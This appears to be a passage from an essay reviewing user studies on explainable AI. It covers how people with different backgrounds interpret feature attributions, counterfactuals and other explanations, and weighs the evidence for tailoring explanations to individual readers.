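*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 university students taking an AI course with 53 Mechanical Turk workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically, but one gave reasons in everyday language, one only stated each move, and one displayed numerical estimates of how good each possible move was, without labels. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, such as intelligence and understandability, and explained their rankings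 in writing.

Both groups read too much into the numbers, but in different ways. Students often saw them as data for finding faults in the robot, even when they could not say what the numbers meant. Some workers thought the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand it. The groups also disagreed about the robot that only stated its moves. The workers were reassured that it did what it said, while some students remarked that a trivial program could print such statements.

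The rankings reflected this. Students had about twice the odds of workers of ranking the robot with numbers higher, and almost nine times the odds when ranking for understandability. Yet both groups found the plain statements easier to understand than the numbers, and there was no quality on which one group significantly preferred the numbers while the other significantly preferred the plain statements. The robot that gave reasons came first overall in both groups, so it would have been an easy choice for a designer who needed one robot for everybody.

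Students and online workers differ in more than their knowledge of AI, and no one took a comprehension test. The numbers also rated possible moves, not features. But the written comments are good evidence that people can form different beliefs from the same numbers. Ehsan and colleagues also cite a workplace study in which business analysts judged a model's overall quality by its accuracy score, while data scientists used the score to think about what kinds of errors the model made.

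Readers also bring their own beliefs about the features. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people, most of them experienced in machine learning, think aloud as they worked with an AI. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. For half of the cases, participants saw the AI's prediction with LIME scores for the features. For the rest, they saw the prediction with two similar examples, each shown with the AI's prediction and the correct answer.

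Participants compared the scores with their own ideas about how much each feature should matter. Two of them, for example, thought age should count for more than education. They also had ideas about interactions. One doubted that self-employment would make much difference to somebody in a trade. Another thought a person's occupation should change how much the other features contributed, but did not know whether it did so in the model, which one score per feature could not have shown.

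Some participants also gave a feature a more specific meaning than it had in the data. When the occupation was "engineer", several imagined a particular type of engineer and judged the score accordingly. Two readers can therefore disagree about whether the same score makes sense because they are imagining different jobs.

| | Correct without AI | With feature scores | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
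| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Participants made better decisions on average when shown similar cases than when shown feature scores. Feature scores did better only when the AI was right and the participant had been wrong without it. In those situations, participants reached the correct answer with feature scores 71 per cent of the time for income and 72 per cent for profession, compared with 67 and 58 per cent with similar cases. So the better explanation depended partly on the case, but the study does not show that it depended on the person. Participants' backgrounds had no significant effect, though 26 people are too few to rule one out, and each person made only eight decisions with each type of explanation.

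### Traits and preferences

Designers who want to tailor explanations need a way to tell readers apart. Personality tests and questions about readers' backgrounds have not done this well so far.

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (*User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, 2024) gave 149 people a tool that flagged offensive comments and used LIME to show the ten most important words in each. Participants then answered questions about how the system worked. Older people scored lower, by about 1.7 points out of 15 for a 30-year difference in age. People who rated higher on openness to new ideas also scored lower. Gender, experience with AI and four other personality traits made no significant difference.

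Nimmo and colleagues suggest that lay users may be much more alike than different, and they question whether explanations should be finely personalised. Their evidence supports the doubt about personalisation better than the claim that people are alike. Age and personality together accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in understanding, and the rest could include large differences between people that the questionnaires did not measure. All participants saw the same type of explanation, so older people might have scored lower with any other type too.

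Several researchers have looked at *need for cognition*, the tendency to seek out and enjoy mental effort. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide whether to approve eight loans. Some worked without AI, some saw only an AI's prediction with accuracy and confidence figures, and the others also saw one of four types of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals. People with high and low need for cognition were about equally accurate. The high group's odds of a correct decision were 1.03 times the low group's, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.85 to 1.25. Both groups said the applicant's details mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation, then the AI's prediction and the accompanying figures.

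This test compared the groups' overall accuracy, so effects could have cancelled out if SHAP values had suited one group and counterfactuals the other. Earlier findings on need for cognition are mixed. Cau and Spano describe a study of song recommendations in which explanations made people with low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with high need for cognition less confident. A follow-up study by the same research group found no effect of the trait on how people perceived the explanations, perhaps because people no longer had to open them to see them.

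*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on preferences. It used *conjoint analysis*, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once and a statistical model estimates how much each difference matters. In two studies, with 216 and 960 respondents, the explanations varied in whether they were counterfactuals or lists of important features, whether they mentioned three features or six, and whether they described those features specifically or in broad categories.

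Preferences depended heavily on the decision. Respondents preferred lists to counterfactuals for approved loans but had no clear preference between them for refused ones. They wanted specific features for loans and broad categories for advertisements. In most conditions, they preferred six features to three, contrary to the common belief that people want the shortest explanation.

Preferences also varied with scores on the cognitive reflection test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the model for refused loans in the first study, an average respondent is estimated to choose specific features over broad categories about 66 per cent of the time, if the explanations are otherwise alike. The figure is 57 per cent for people who scored one standard deviation lower and 75 per cent for those who scored one standard deviation higher. Both groups would still choose specific features more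 often than not, so specific features would be the better choice for both.

Respondents chose on behalf of an imaginary customer. They took a short quiz on the explanation formats beforehand, but Ramon and colleagues did not measure which explanations people understood best. Preference and performance do not always match. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, people found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP values, but the two had similar estimated effects on accuracy.

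### What would show that tailoring is needed

Different readers need different explanations if an explanation that is better for some is worse for others. The table shows three invented sets of test scores for two readers, Eve and Finn.

| | Eve, attribution | Eve, counterfactual | Finn, attribution | Finn, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn scores lower with both | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
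| Only Eve benefits from the attribution | 90% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Each does better with a different explanation | 90% | 70% | 40% | 60% |

If Finn scores lower with both explanations, the two readers differ widely, but the attribution is still the better explanation for both. The gender difference in the Dutch house-price experiment could be of this kind. Röber and colleagues report that it went beyond differences in education and knowledge of AI.

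If the attribution helps only Eve but does Finn no harm, designers can still give it to everybody. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) cites a similar result from a decision game, in which explanations of an AI's advice helped only people who played poorly. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) found that the effect of explanations in a tutoring system varied with students' characteristics, and concluded that explanations should be personalised. That conclusion follows only if some students would do better with a different explanation, or with none, and not if they just benefit less than others from the same one.

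Eve and Finn need different explanations only in the last row, where the effect of the explanation depends on the reader, just as the effect of a cough depends on the fever. Both explanations average 65 per cent, so a study that reported only averages would show no difference between them.

Researchers would also have to find the same pattern when they retested the same people. Suppose 100 people each answer ten questions with an attribution and ten with a counterfactual, and everyone has a 70 per cent chance of getting any question right. By luck alone, about 23 of them will get at least two more questions right with the attribution than with the counterfactual, and about 23 others will do the reverse. These apparent preferences would not carry over to a second test.

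Researchers may establish that people differ without being able to say how any one person differs. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined which features of AI responses people reward. It found evidence of stable differences between people across the whole sample, but estimates for individuals based on some of their conversations hardly agreed with estimates based on others. A simulation showed that a study of that design would be expected to produce such weak agreement even if the differences were real. A system that tailored its answers to these estimates would mostly be responding to noise.

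The best evidence for tailoring comes from *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026). The study's 122 participants first wrote about four offers, such as a mobile-phone plan and a meal-kit service. A program used each person's answers to estimate which kinds of information, such as price or travel, that person tended to emphasise. In a later session, participants read six sentences about each of four recommended leisure activities, such as a concert. The wording stayed the same, but each participant saw a different type of sentence order for each activity. They answered two questions about each activity after the text disappeared.

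| Basis for the order of the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The reader's own earlier answers | 86.5% |
| Another participant's earlier answers | 66.0% |
| The average of all the other participants | 63.9% |
| A language model's choice, given the reader's profile | 73.0% |

The researchers gave each person's order to exactly one other participant, so the same set of orders produced both the 86.5 per cent for participants' own orders and the 66.0 per cent for another participant's. Any orders that were simply clearer than others would have raised both figures. The gap suggests that an order helps the person it came from more than it helps somebody else. The low score for the average order also makes it less likely that one order would have suited everybody.

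A gap of 20 percentage points is surprisingly large for moving a few sentences, and an independent group should try to reproduce it. The questions tested memory as well as understanding. With only two questions per order and no repeat test, the results cannot show which individuals benefited. The earlier answers came from a separate session about different subjects, so the habits they reflected seem to have lasted at least a few days. But the sentences contained facts about films and concerts, which are easier to understand than a model's scores.

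| Study | Outcome | Did each person see several types? | Did the better type differ between readers? | Did a retest confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsan and colleagues | Rankings and comments | Yes | Not between the two groups | No retest |
| Chen and colleagues | Correct decisions | Yes | Not reported | No retest |
| Nimmo and colleagues | Understanding | No | Not tested | No retest |
| Cau and Spano | Correct decisions | No | Not tested | No retest |
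| Ramon and colleagues | Preferences | Yes | Not between cognitive styles | No retest |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Preferences | Yes | Probably | Yes, in a second session |
| Munduku and Negre | Understanding and memory | Yes | Yes, on average | No retest |

None of these studies meets the whole standard. Choudhury and colleagues came closest to a retest, but they measured which changes people preferred to make rather than what people understood. Munduku and Negre found the right kind of difference in comprehension but did not retest it. Researchers could use their exchange of orders to study attributions by giving each reader both the explanation chosen for them and one chosen for someone else.

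### Alternatives to one fixed explanation

Designers can show several explanations side by side without knowing anything about the reader. For the patient with fever and cough, they would print +5, −3 and +1 for the cough, each with the question it answers. Several explanations take longer to read than one, and readers may pick the number that suits them. They may also mistake agreement between explanations for proof, as one participant did in interviews by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi.

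Choosing an explanation to fit each person's question gives people less to read and addresses the different things they want to know. But people have to know what to ask. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may need to know what to do next, and a correct answer to her question may not tell her. A guided conversation like the Explanation Navigator's can help, though it takes time and needs access to the model.

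*ReLay* (2026) compared plain-language summaries written by experts with summaries that a language model had tailored to readers' questions and backgrounds. On average, readers understood the tailored summaries better and rated them as clearer. But the benefit did not vary systematically with readers' demographics, health or familiarity with the topic. The chance to ask questions may have helped more than the tailoring. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with summaries tailored to somebody else.

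Some tools give readers even more control. In *CafGa* (2025), people who had never used attributions customised explanations of a language model's output, and experts then compared their versions with automatic ones. This comparison can show whether the customised explanations help experts, but not whether the people who made them understood the model any better. More control can also be a burden, as it was for the students who used sliders to generate counterfactuals.

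Personalised explanations take less effort to use, but the system first needs information about each reader. Munduku and Negre needed four written answers from each person, and 13 of the 135 people who began that stage did not finish it. A wrong profile can also do harm, since readers who got somebody else's order did much worse than those who got their own. If a bank gives two refused applicants different explanations, they will find it harder to compare how it treated them.

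The greatest danger of personalising explanations is that they will repeat what readers already believe. In the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, disagreement with a feature's score was one of the main ways participants noticed that the AI might be wrong. A system that showed people mainly the features they already considered important would remove that warning. Agreement could be misleading even without personalisation. In 14 cases, participants had judged a person's income correctly on their own, but the AI was wrong. After seeing the AI's prediction and the feature scores, they gave the wrong answer in eight of these cases. In three of the eight, they had agreed with the scores but had looked at only some of the features.

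Readers may not notice the problem with personalised explanations, because they may like them more. Munduku and Negre cite research by Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff in which personalised explanations of recommendations satisfied people more but helped them less in making good decisions.

Changing only the order of the sentences is safer, because every reader still gets the same facts. In Munduku and Negre's experiment, matching the order to the reader improved comprehension but did not make people more likely to accept the recommendation. This could also work for attributions if every reader got the same scores and the same baseline. But a lender who always sees self-employment first may stop reading before reaching the savings, so an important interaction should appear near the top even if the reader's profile would put it last.
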